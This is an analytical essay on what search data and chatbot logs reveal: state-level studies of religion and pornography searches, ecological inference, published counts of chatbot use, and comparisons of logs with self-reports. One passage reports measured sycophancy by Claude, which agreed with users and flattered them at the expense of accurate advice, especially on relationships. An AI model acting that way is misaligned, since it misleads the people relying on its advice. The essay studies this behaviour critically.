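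In *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths by suicide*, Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried to find better search terms by asking 196 people who had used British mental health services what they had typed when looking up suicide online. The researchers drew 36 terms from the answers. This improves on researchers guessing at the terms, but searches for them were still only modestly associated with deaths by suicide.

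*Cross-Correlation Analysis of Monthly Google Search Volume and Suicide in Taiwan, 2012–2022* reports more promising results for forecasting. Of 37 search terms, "pain" and "Taiwan economy" positively predicted monthly suicides in the whole population. But the researchers tested each term at three time lags, for a total of 111 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, five or six of those would be expected to be significant by chance.

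### Religion and pornography in the American states

Researchers can compare survey answers, searches and purchases related to pornography. In surveys, evangelicals report the lowest consumption of any American religious group, according to Pacific Standard's *Praise the Lord, Google the Porn*. Yet several studies have found more sexual searches in more religious states.

MacInnis and Hodson (2014), in *Do American States with More Religious or Conservative Populations Search More*, compared Gallup's figures on religion with seven kinds of search in 2011 and 2012. More religious states searched more for "sex," with a correlation of about 0.5 in both years, or about 0.4 after controls for population, economic output, poverty and internet use. The correlation for "porn" was weaker (0.27 and 0.36) and fell to almost zero after the same controls (−0.01 and 0.07). "Sex" is an ambiguous search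 term, and MacInnis and Hodson accept that some searchers may have wanted information about conventional married sex.

Whitehead and Perry, in *Unbuckling the Bible Belt*, did find a link between religion and searches for "porn." As Dolan (2017) reports in *Study finds religious factors linked to searches for online pornography*, the word made up a larger share of searches in states with more evangelicals, more believers in God, more people who take the Bible literally, or higher church attendance. The share of Catholics made no difference. Whitehead and Perry used different controls from MacInnis and Hodson, including age, education and marriage, and measured religion in more detail. On politics, MacInnis and Hodson found more searches for sexual images in conservative states, whereas Whitehead and Perry's abstract, quoted in Discover Magazine's *Which state Googles porn the most?*, links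 conservatism to fewer searches for porn.

*Red Light States* (Edelman, 2009) measured purchases using the zip codes of subscribers to one of the ten largest sellers of online pornography. Utah had the highest rate, with 5.47 subscribers per 1,000 households with broadband, and Montana had the lowest, with 1.92. Regions with more regular churchgoers had about as many subscribers as other regions, though fewer of their subscriptions began on a Sunday. But states where more people told pollsters that they never doubted God's existence had more subscribers.

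A state's rank for pornography use also depends on what the count is divided by. Mississippi ranked third in the country for pornography subscriptions per broadband household, but fourth from the bottom for subscriptions per resident, because so few people there had broadband. Google Trends has a similar weakness, since it divides by all searches. If people in poorer, more religious states used Google less for work and shopping, pornography would make up a larger share of their searches even if they watched no more of it.

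*A review of pornography use research* (Gmeiner, Price and Worley, 2015) compares four measures. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations each measure rises when a state's religiosity rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Correlation with Google searches | Link with religiosity | Same link after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches, 2013–14 | – | 0.61 | 0.22 |
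| Survey: viewed pornography in the past year, 2012 | 0.65 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Page views on Pornhub, a largely free site, 2013 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Paid subscriptions, 2006–08 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Searches, survey answers and page views broadly agree about which states use more pornography. This is some reassurance about the survey, because its ranking should look quite different from the others if people lied far more in some states than in others. Subscriptions match none of the other measures. Utah, for example, ranks first for subscriptions and last for Pornhub views. Most visitors to pornographic sites never pay, so one seller's customers are a poor guide to other users.

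The evidence for a link with religion is much weaker. Only the 0.61 for Google searches is statistically significant, and it falls to an insignificant 0.22 after controls. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 50 states. The 0.49 for subscriptions has a standard error of 0.31, so it is compatible with either no link or a strong one.

### How a religious state can search more when religious people search less

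Suppose the link between religious states and searches is real. It still wouldn't follow that religious people are doing the searching. Take two imaginary states in which everyone makes the same number of searches overall:

| | Religious residents | Searches for pornography per 1,000, religious people | Same, other people | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 70% | 4 | 12 | 6.4 |
| State B | 30% | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |

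Suppose that in two states, A and B, religious people search for pornography a third as often as their non-religious neighbours. State A is more religious but still has the higher search rate, because both groups there search twice as often as the same groups in B.

A researcher using Google Trends sees only something like the last column. For State A, the researcher knows that

0.7 × (rate among religious people) + 0.3 × (rate among others) = 6.4,

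which is one equation with two unknowns. The rate among religious people could be anything from 0 to about 9.1. This is the problem of ecological inference in its simplest form, and more data from State A won't solve it. Comparing states solves it only if each kind of person behaves the same way everywhere. That may be roughly true of gun owners searching for "gun." It is a bad assumption about religion, which may change how a whole community behaves.

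State search totals fit four different explanations. MacInnis and Hodson favour the view that conservative and religious people are privately drawn to what they publicly oppose, but they concede that liberals living in restrictive places might be doing the searching. In Dolan's interview, Whitehead suggests that people of all kinds may turn to pornography where the community disapproves of other sexual outlets, or that the searchers may be teenagers in evangelical homes, who tend to get less sex education.

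To choose between them, researchers need to know the religion of individual people as well as where they live. *Do People in Conservative States Really Watch More Porn?* (Perry and Whitehead, 2020) used a national survey that asked 14,355 adults when they had last intentionally looked at pornography. People who attended services more often, or were more politically conservative, reported looking less recently. Living in a state with more evangelicals or conservatives made no significant difference. Differences between states accounted for only about 1.3% of the variation in people's answers, so researchers can learn very little about individuals from a ranking of states.

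Perry and Whitehead found one exception, in that evangelicals in conservative states reported more recent viewing than evangelicals elsewhere. This was the only clear result among the four such combinations they tested, so it could be a fluke. But lying is unlikely to explain it, because evangelicals in conservative states presumably have more reason than others to hide their viewing.

These are survey answers, though, and religious people may be less willing to admit to watching pornography. Tracking software avoids this problem by recording what people view. In *Study finds mainstream Christians and non-religious equally likely to use online pornography* (2023), Pascal Siegers describes earlier research in which people reported spending an average of 24 minutes a week on pornography, while their browsing records showed 37. *A Re-evaluation of Online Pornography Use in Germany*, by von Andrian-Werburg,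 Siegers and Breuer (2023), uses data from a German tracking panel. According to a summary by the research institute GESIS, Catholics, Protestants and people with no religion were equally likely to use pornography, while members of minority religions were less likely to. The results may not hold for American evangelicals, and people who agree to tracking may be unusual. But this is better evidence about religious people's behaviour than any comparison of states, and it doesn't support the idea that they secretly watch more or, for the main churches, that they watch less.

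*Understanding the Role of Religion in Shaping Cross-National and Domestic Attitudes* (Adamczyk, Liu and Scott, 2021) found that people in religiously conservative parts of the United States both disapprove of pornography more and search for it more. Even if the same people were doing both, their disapproval could be sincere.

The state comparison would be harder to repeat today. Since 2023, 25 states have passed age-verification laws that led Pornhub and other large sites to block local visitors. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026) estimates that about 30 of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites continued through VPNs, which make a computer appear to be somewhere else. Some traffic from these states will therefore appear to come from other places.

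### Errors in the search series itself

Google Trends draws a sample of searches, so two downloads of the same series can differ. Tran and colleagues requested the same series on ten consecutive days and measured how well the results agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For "depression" in the United States, agreement was 0.99. For the German equivalent in Austria, a much smaller country, it was 0.63. Averaging several downloads helps a great deal. If single downloads have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* downloads has a reliability of

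*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which for *r* = 0.63 and *k* = 10 comes to about 0.95, the figure Tran and colleagues found. The noise can change a study's conclusions. With a single Austrian download, more searches for "Selbstmord" (suicide) preceded more suicides two months later. With the average of ten, that result disappeared, and more searches preceded *fewer* suicides three months later.

Averaging does not correct for words whose meaning varies. Gmeiner and colleagues found that searches for "porn," "xxx" and "sex" rise and fall together but searches for "pornography" are unrelated to them, probably because people who type the full word want information about the subject. Meanings also change over time. Before 2020, many people who typed "corona" were looking for the beer, so a chart of searches for the word across that year mixes searches about the beer with searches about the virus.

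Autocomplete affects which words people use. Google completes half-typed queries partly based on other people's searches, so a popular phrase can become more popular because Google suggests it. A researcher may then mistake Google's suggestion for the searcher's own wording. News coverage similarly affects which subjects people search for. Tran and colleagues cite a study of Britain and Japan in which searches about a particular suicide method increased after media reports about it. Statistical methods can remove a sudden spike, but correcting for a subject that stays in the news for a year is much harder.

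Chatbots could disrupt long search series more than any of these. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 searches concern a certain symptom, and that half the people who have it start asking a chatbot instead. If they still use Google for everything else, the symptom's share of searches falls to about 10 in 10,000, although just as many people are ill. A fall in searches of every kind would distort the data less, because Google Trends shows shares, not counts. The problem arises when some questions move to chatbots faster than others, and personal questions that need a long explanation seem especially likely to move. To correct for this, researchers would need data on what people now ask chatbots, which search logs don't contain.

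## What do people ask chatbots, and why do the published figures differ?

Several large counts of what people ask chatbots have appeared since September 2025, and some seem to contradict each other. According to Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), an internal OpenAI document puts life advice at 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic finds that people ask for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Researchers at Rutgers University have published two figures for health, 10% and 22%, from the same panel of users. All of these figures could be right because they measure different things.

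### The main counts

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presented Chatterji and colleagues' study, when it came out, as the largest study of consumer use so far. OpenAI released an update in October 2026, which Rijo (2026) examined file by file in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows a panel of Americans who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for a year. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers only people who want advice about their own lives. In all four, a language model sorted the conversations.

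| Count | Period | Sample | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | To mid-2025 | About 1 million ChatGPT conversations | Messages |
| OpenAI's update | July 2024 to September 2026 | 1 million ChatGPT messages a month, from adults | Messages |
| Rutgers University | July 2025 to June 2026 | 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations by 65,689 adults | Conversations |
| Anthropic | March and April 2026 | 1 million Claude conversations, cut to about 639,000 | One conversation per user |

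Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming and self-expression were both small. A Harvard summary of the study adds that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total over the study period. The update shows large changes since 2024:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
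|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Some of this may come from new users joining rather than existing users changing their habits. Rijo reports that adults under 25 sent 39.3% of messages at the start of the period and 30.6% at the end, while the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. Totals can't separate the two explanations, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed over six months, which suggests that newcomers could account for a good deal of it.

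OpenAI's two releases are also not fully consistent. The first put non-work messages at 73% in mid-2025, and the update puts them at about 68% in September 2026. Those two figures alone suggest that the share of work messages rose, but the update shows it falling by almost 20 points over the period it covers. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for looking things up, which now makes up about one message in five but has grown by less than earlier data suggested. OpenAI gave the classifier the same instructions both times, so the sample or the model applying them may have changed. It is safer to read a trend within one release than across two.

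In the Rutgers figures, questions about schoolwork climb in late August, dip at Thanksgiving and fall by half over the winter break, as they should if the classifier recognises schoolwork. Health is the largest of the 28 subjects, ahead of work and making images. Its share peaks at about one conversation in eight around 5 and 6 am, perhaps partly because few people are asking about work then.

In Anthropic's study, 27% of the guidance conversations were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. The other domains were personal development, legal matters, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

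All of these samples leave people out. The United Nations University notes that the first ChatGPT study excluded business and education accounts, under-18s and anyone who was logged out. The update also excludes people who have deleted their accounts or told OpenAI not to train on their data. People who type embarrassing things have more reason than others to opt out, and members of the Rutgers panel had to agree to show their conversations to researchers. Both sources therefore probably undercount the subjects people most want to keep private.

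### Messages, conversations or people

The measured share of chatbot use that goes to personal advice and emotional support depends heavily on whether a study counts messages, conversations or users. Suppose three people have 20 conversations totalling 80 messages, and the only one seeking personal advice is a 24-message conversation about a breakup. Personal advice then makes up 30% of messages and 5% of conversations, and a third of the users have asked for it. OpenAI's public data are based on message counts, so long conversations weigh more. Rutgers counts conversations, so a two-line question about a rash weighs as much as an hour-long discussion of a divorce.

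Anthropic used yet another unit, one conversation per user. It drew a million conversations at random and removed each user's extras, which left 639,000. The 6% is 37,657 of those. Someone who writes code with Claude all day therefore counts no more than someone who asked a single question about a job offer, although the heavy user was more likely to appear in the sample. If heavy users mostly bring work to Claude, counting every conversation would have given a figure below 6%.

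Counts of people tend to give the most striking numbers. Rutgers University reports that 49% of its panel had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. That sounds like a lot, but it is surprisingly few. The panel averaged about 52 conversations each. If everyone had that many, and each conversation had a 10.2% chance of being mainly about health regardless of who was having it, the share with at least one would be

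1 − (1 − 0.102)⁵² ≈ 99.6%.

The real figure is about half that, so use must be very uneven. Many panel members probably had only a handful of conversations, and some people must ask about health repeatedly while others never do. The 10.2% therefore describes ChatGPT's traffic much better than it describes a typical user's interests.

### Main subject or any mention

The two Rutgers figures for health differ because the researchers counted conversations in two ways. For the 10.2%, a language model read the person's side of each conversation and picked one main subject from the list of 28. For the 22%, a classifier checked every conversation for health, which included emotional support. A conversation about asking a manager for sick leave might count as work under the first method and as health under the second.

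Emotional support makes up 20% of the health conversations in the larger count, or about 4.4% of all conversations (0.20 × 22%). Without it, health would still be at 17.6%, so including it explains at most 4.4 points of the 11.8-point gap. Most of the rest seems to come from checking each conversation for health instead of choosing a single subject for it.

For a study of values, the larger figure is often better, because people usually bring up their health while asking about something else. They mention a bad back while choosing a mattress, or a father's dementia while asking about jobs closer to home, and a label that records only the main subject may miss what they care about. The smaller figure is more useful for describing how people divide their use among subjects, because the shares add up to 100%.

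Karnam and colleagues also found that health was the most common topic among their 300 donors, at 10.1%. The near-perfect match with the Rutgers result is encouraging but partly luck, because the two projects used different topic lists and very different groups of people.

### What counts as advice

Anthropic defines personal guidance as asking what one should do in one's own life, as in "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excludes requests for facts or general opinions. OpenAI's similarly named "practical guidance" covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions. Because the categories differ, OpenAI's 28.1% and Anthropic's 6% don't show that ChatGPT's users are nearly five times as likely as Claude's to want advice about their lives.

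Someone exhausted by work might send a chatbot three different messages in one evening. "What are the signs of burnout?" is a health question, but Anthropic's definition excludes it because it is a request for facts. "Should I quit before I burn out?" fits the definition and would probably go under careers. "I had an awful day and need to tell someone" contains no request, so Anthropic would have no reason to count it as guidance, though Rutgers could count it as emotional support.

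The figures differ most on relationships. They make up 12% of Anthropic's guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the 639,000 conversations. Sky TG24 reports that almost half of the life advice in OpenAI's internal figure concerns relationships, which would be about 7% of ChatGPT conversations, ten times Anthropic's share. Much of this gap could come from how each company defines life advice, or from the products themselves, if people mostly use Claude for work and ChatGPT for everything else. Measuring how much each contributes would require running one classifier on both companies' conversations.

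Figures about work have the same problem. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI matched conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs. Anthropic used specific job tasks, which it grouped into its own hierarchy. Microsoft and OpenAI used a standard set of broader work activities but reported the results at different levels of detail. A report based on job activities also has no obvious category for a conversation about a breakup. OpenAI's October report on work covers only work-related messages, which by its own figures make up less than a third of consumer use.

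### Can outsiders check the companies' figures?

In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel says of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing collections of conversations that users agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, from 2023 to 2025. Longpre says that no single company's report "tells the whole story" and that the reports tend to miss differences between a company's own models.

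The Observatory lets outsiders apply one set of categories to several chatbots, which none of the company reports allow. But it can't show what share of all chatbot use concerns any particular subject, because its conversations come from seven projects that people joined for different reasons, and the combined collection isn't a random sample.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how different such collections are. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, including two versions of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and conversations people had shared publicly. They deleted tell-tale marks such as the tags that replace names, hid the chatbots' replies, and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each conversation came from. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

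Suh and Chang then tested whether the subject matter explained this. For three pairs of datasets, they selected conversations so that both datasets had the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-ups and lengths, using the Observatory's categories for the first three. The classifier's accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points and stayed between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two datasets can therefore have the same mix of topics and still contain noticeably different conversations. Suh and Chang don't isolate the causes, which could include who the users were, what the site offered them and when they used it. They stress that their method can't identify a representative dataset.

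Companies can instead let outsiders study their traffic. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May through Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, and the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

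The independent researchers saw only Clio's usual category descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out what else the company withheld. Anthropic left out business customers entirely, and it altered or removed categories that described how users got around Claude's safeguards. These categories covered 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford data and 3.85% in the Oxford data. Anthropic also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

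The main limit on the outside groups' independence was how they could test their questions. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks, but each new version from an outside group would have needed another privacy review. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude does, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

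The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of Claude conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. The person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word. In the Oxford group's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Their patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

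The Stanford result about who sets the direction is easier to trust than the Oxford results because the text usually shows instructions but often doesn't show feelings. Anthropic warns that its original tests of the system covered only topics, so they didn't validate Claude's judgements of users' emotions. The Oxford associations also don't show whether the user's mood or Claude's behaviour came first, and a cheerful user may make Claude warmer.

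Anthropic's guidance to the researchers includes a hypothetical example that matters for extracting values from transcripts. In it, a researcher asks for each user's attitude towards running. Claude has to answer for every conversation, so it might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Combining 250,000 such answers would produce a precise-looking distribution of attitudes that hardly anyone expressed. Giving the classifier a "not applicable" option and filtering out irrelevant conversations first both help.

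### How a chat differs from a search

Thelma Arnold typed the two-word queries "hand tremors" and "dry mouth" into AOL's search box, while a message in WildChat averages almost 300 tokens, although pasted documents account for some of that length. Chatbot users also send follow-up messages. Karnam and colleagues' donors had about 825,000 exchanges in 138,000 conversations, an average of about six per conversation.

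A long transcript may cover several topics, because people often change the subject without opening a new chat. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 Americans had typed into ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers split the histories where the wording changed abruptly, which produced about 395,000 single-topic stretches averaging about 2.8 prompts. They left conversations of ten prompts or fewer whole, so the true average per topic may be lower.

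Even a short chat can show where else a person has sought help and why they are using AI, which a search query almost never does. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having turned to other sources of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. That figure is a minimum, since nobody asked the others whether they had done the same. Some people said they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. Someone who writes that they have no insurance has largely explained why they didn't ask a doctor.

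People also use chatbots to produce things and carry out tasks. A search engine traditionally finds existing pages, while a chatbot can write a letter for the user. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing dominates work use, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to produce something or carry out a task are more than twice as common in work use as in other use. But Google found that less than 10% of its conversations about non-routine office work were attempts to automate a task from start to finish. Most of the rest involved partial drafts, revisions, ideas or looking things up.

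Partial delegation is better evidence about preferences than full delegation, because people have to say what is wrong with a draft. Someone who replies "less grovelling" has compared two tones and chosen one. The nearest equivalent in a query log is a rephrased search or a click on the third result instead of the first, and neither comes with a reason. But many chats contain no such feedback. In the Rutgers data, 80% of health conversations ask a question and only 6% ask ChatGPT to write or produce something, so on health people use it much like a search engine. Only 19% of political conversations include a reaction to an answer.

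Search logs and chat logs are also merging. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Suri and colleagues (2024) sorted 80,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, a chatbot built into a search engine, into 25 broad categories. *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Google's study draws on 15 million conversations and includes AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search. A question typed into AI Mode could reasonably count as a search or a chat, so researchers comparing the two have to decide how to classify it.

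### Are people more honest with a chatbot?

If people are candid with search engines because they want results, they should be even more candid with chatbots, since someone who asks for marriage advice without mentioning their drinking will get worse advice. But a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can express approval or disapproval of the user, so people face some of the pressure to make a good impression that they would feel with an interviewer.

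This matters most in relationship advice. Chatbots are prone to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Anthropic had a model grade whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One common form was agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

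Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, sometimes by supplying a lot of one-sided detail. People may therefore be frank about private facts while presenting themselves as the injured party. A researcher who reads "he never listens to me" learns that the writer cares about being heard, but shouldn't treat the complaint as a fact about the marriage. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. By the end of a conversation, the writer may also be repeating a description that Claude supplied.

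The amount of encouragement also changes with each model. Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to build artificial training scenarios for its next models. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had given in, and Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Whatever the cause, a researcher comparing transcripts from before and after the change might mistake a difference between models for a difference between people.

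### What each kind of log adds about values

Search totals remain better than chat transcripts for comparing places and following a subject over decades, since they cover far more people and start long before chatbots existed. They are also less influenced by the system's suggestions, apart from autocomplete. But they mostly show that people were interested in something, while chat transcripts can also show why when people explain themselves.

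The topic counts that companies publish lose most of this advantage. Rutgers found that 7.8% of conversations involve politics, government or law. Of those, 53% concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concern society at large. A rise in the "politics" count could therefore mean that people care more about how the country is run, or that more of them are filing tax returns.

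Conversations about personal decisions are more promising. A person who asks "Should I take the job?" lists considerations, such as the salary, the longer commute and a mother who lives nearby, but hasn't yet formed the preference that a researcher would like to record. If the mother comes up again when the same person asks about a holiday and then about a house, that is fairly good evidence that being close to her matters to them. Anthropic's sample can't show such a pattern because it keeps only one conversation per person, but the donated histories and the Rutgers panel could.

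## Do people's transcripts match what they report about themselves?

People might describe their chatbot use quite differently from how it appears in donated histories and company counts. Several research teams can now compare survey answers with logs, often from the same people. One of the largest gaps between the two is on Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners.

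### Companionship on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. The researchers looked for companionship in three places:

| Evidence | People | Share showing companionship |
|---|---|---|
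| Choice of one main purpose from a list | 1,131 | 11.8% |
| Description, in their own words, of their relationship with the chatbot they use most | 1,131 | 51.0% |
| At least one companion-like conversation in the donated chats | 237 | 92.9% |

The 51.0% is also a survey result. Half the participants freely used words such as "friend," "companion" or "romantic partner," so they were probably not trying to hide these relationships from researchers. Even among people who had chosen some other main purpose, 46.8% used such words. These answers can both be honest, since someone can use a chatbot mainly for another purpose and also consider it a friend. The descriptions of 41.4% of participants fitted more than one kind of use, but the first question let them pick only one. Asking about a "relationship" also encourages people to answer in those terms.

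The 92.9% is high partly because one conversation is enough to count. Donors gave an average of about 20 sessions each. If companionship came up in just one session in eight, at random, the share of donors with at least one such session would be

1 − (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 93%.

The donated chats were much more intimate than that. Zhang and colleagues found people seeking emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. But it is hard to tell whether the user or a character wants the support. A user who types "please don't leave me tonight" may be lonely, or may be writing the lines of a soldier's wife in a war story. The study's language models sorted the chats by content, and the same words can appear in both cases. Zhang and colleagues accept that some companion-like conversation is part of the storytelling.

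The 92.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. Zhang and colleagues report that only 47.8% of donors who had not chosen companionship as their main purpose had a companion-like conversation. About 133 people in the whole survey chose companionship. Even if all of them had donated chats and had such a conversation, the total would be only about 77% of donors. The two reported percentages must use different definitions or different groups, unless one is a mistake. Only a fifth of participants donated chats, so neither percentage necessarily applies to the rest.

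On all three measures, people who showed more companionship use reported lower well-being, after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how intensively people used the chatbots. This suggests that all three measure something real, although it doesn't show that the chatbots made anyone unhappy, because unhappy people may turn to them for company. Other results depend on the measure. The link with low well-being was stronger among intensive users when the researchers used the single-choice answer, but there was no clear sign of this in the free descriptions or the chats.

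### Stated purposes and logged topics

Karnam and colleagues also surveyed the 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. When asked about their main purposes for using ChatGPT, 71% chose learning and education, 67% daily life and decisions, 46% entertainment and casual conversation, and 45% medical advice. Yet health, the largest topic in their logs, made up only 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4%.

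These results are compatible. The survey percentages are shares of people, who could choose several purposes, while the log percentages are shares of conversations. If all donors had equally many conversations and only the 45% who chose medical advice asked about health, about 22% of those people's conversations would have to be about health to produce the 10.1%. "Learning" is even harder to compare because it is a reason for a conversation and could apply to almost any topic. Someone asking about interest rates may be studying for an exam or choosing a mortgage. A stricter test would be to check whether the donors who chose medical advice are the ones who asked for it.

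Estimates of companionship in the donors' logs also depend heavily on how it is counted. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of donors treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month, but such exchanges made up only 9.1% of the average donor's total. Role-play accounted for 43.3% of the companion use and mental health for 24.3%. The role-play may be weak evidence of whether a donor is lonely. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and its relationship labels matched those of human annotators only 72% of the time.

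### Who calls ChatGPT a friend?

A more direct test is to check whether people who say they feel close to a chatbot also write to it that way. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, tried this with users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They showed users a short pop-up survey in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users," who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day.

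The researchers ran 25 classifiers on the transcripts to look for signs of emotion, such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT using a pet name. No human read the conversations. The comparison between survey answers and classifier results covered only about 400 people, because participants had to have completed the survey and have a chat history more than 80% in English.

People who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" had more conversations in which they expressed affection, sought support or attributed human qualities to ChatGPT. The same group therefore appears more attached in both the survey and the logs. But Phang and colleagues compared group averages, which doesn't establish that anyone could reliably guess one person's answer from their chats.

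ChatGPT's own behaviour may account for some of the agreement. It tended to use pet names with people who called it a friend. The pet names may make users feel close to ChatGPT, or it may use them because the users do.

Phang and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids part of this problem. They measured the loneliness of 981 people with a standard questionnaire, then gave them special ChatGPT accounts for 28 days. Those who reported being lonelier later had more emotional conversations, which can't have influenced their earlier answers. This is probably the best evidence that what people report about their feelings shows up in their chats.

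The experiment also suggests that logs alone can mislead about whether speaking aloud brings out people's emotions. In ordinary use, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, ChatGPT's side of the conversation showed more emotional signs in text. The difference in ordinary use may therefore come largely from who chooses to talk aloud and what they want to talk about.

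Emotional use was also very uneven. Among about 6,000 power users, most triggered most of the classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. If 100 people had the same number of conversations each, and 1% were emotional for 90 of them and 40% for the other ten, those ten would produce about 82% of all the emotional conversations. A survey of the 100 would correctly find that most of them rarely talk to ChatGPT about their feelings, while a researcher reading the emotional transcripts would mostly be reading conversations from the same ten people.

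### How well people know their own habits

People can give wrong answers without hiding anything, because they don't know the right ones. The best evidence on this predates chatbots. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies that compared people's reports of how much they used phones, social media and other digital media with logs of their use. The average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38.

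If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that when one person reports more use than another, they really do use more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Questionnaires about "problematic" use had an even weaker correlation with the amount of use, 0.25, although they are meant to measure something besides hours.

Group averages were often wrong too. The average answer came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. People overestimated in 23 comparisons and underestimated in 23. If embarrassment were the main cause, most of the errors should be underestimates. The even split fits poor memory better. People pick up their phones dozens of times a day, often while doing something else, and few keep count.

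Some of the error is systematic, however. Parry and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy of self-reports depended on how much people used their devices, and one in which it was related to their well-being. That is a serious problem for research on whether phones make people unhappy, because unhappy people may misjudge their use differently from everyone else. The logs have faults too. Some tracking tools, for example, count an app running in the background as active use.

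Results for AI look similar so far. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up about 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. The researchers asked only the public how often they used AI, and the answers correlated moderately with the browsing records.

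Some of the people whose answers didn't match may have been right. The study covered only Google Chrome and left out mobile apps, so someone who used ChatGPT every day on a phone would appear never to use it. Visits are also a crude measure of use, because an hour-long conversation can take place on one page while an hour of shopping may involve fifty pages.

Voncken (2025) is more positive about surveys. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories. It concludes that people's answers give a workable picture of how much they use ChatGPT, while logs add detail about how they use it and for what. Surveys easily miss one-line exchanges, for example. Voncken compared groups without linking each person's answers to their own history, so some people's overestimates could have cancelled out others'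 underestimates.

### Lying, forgetting and counting

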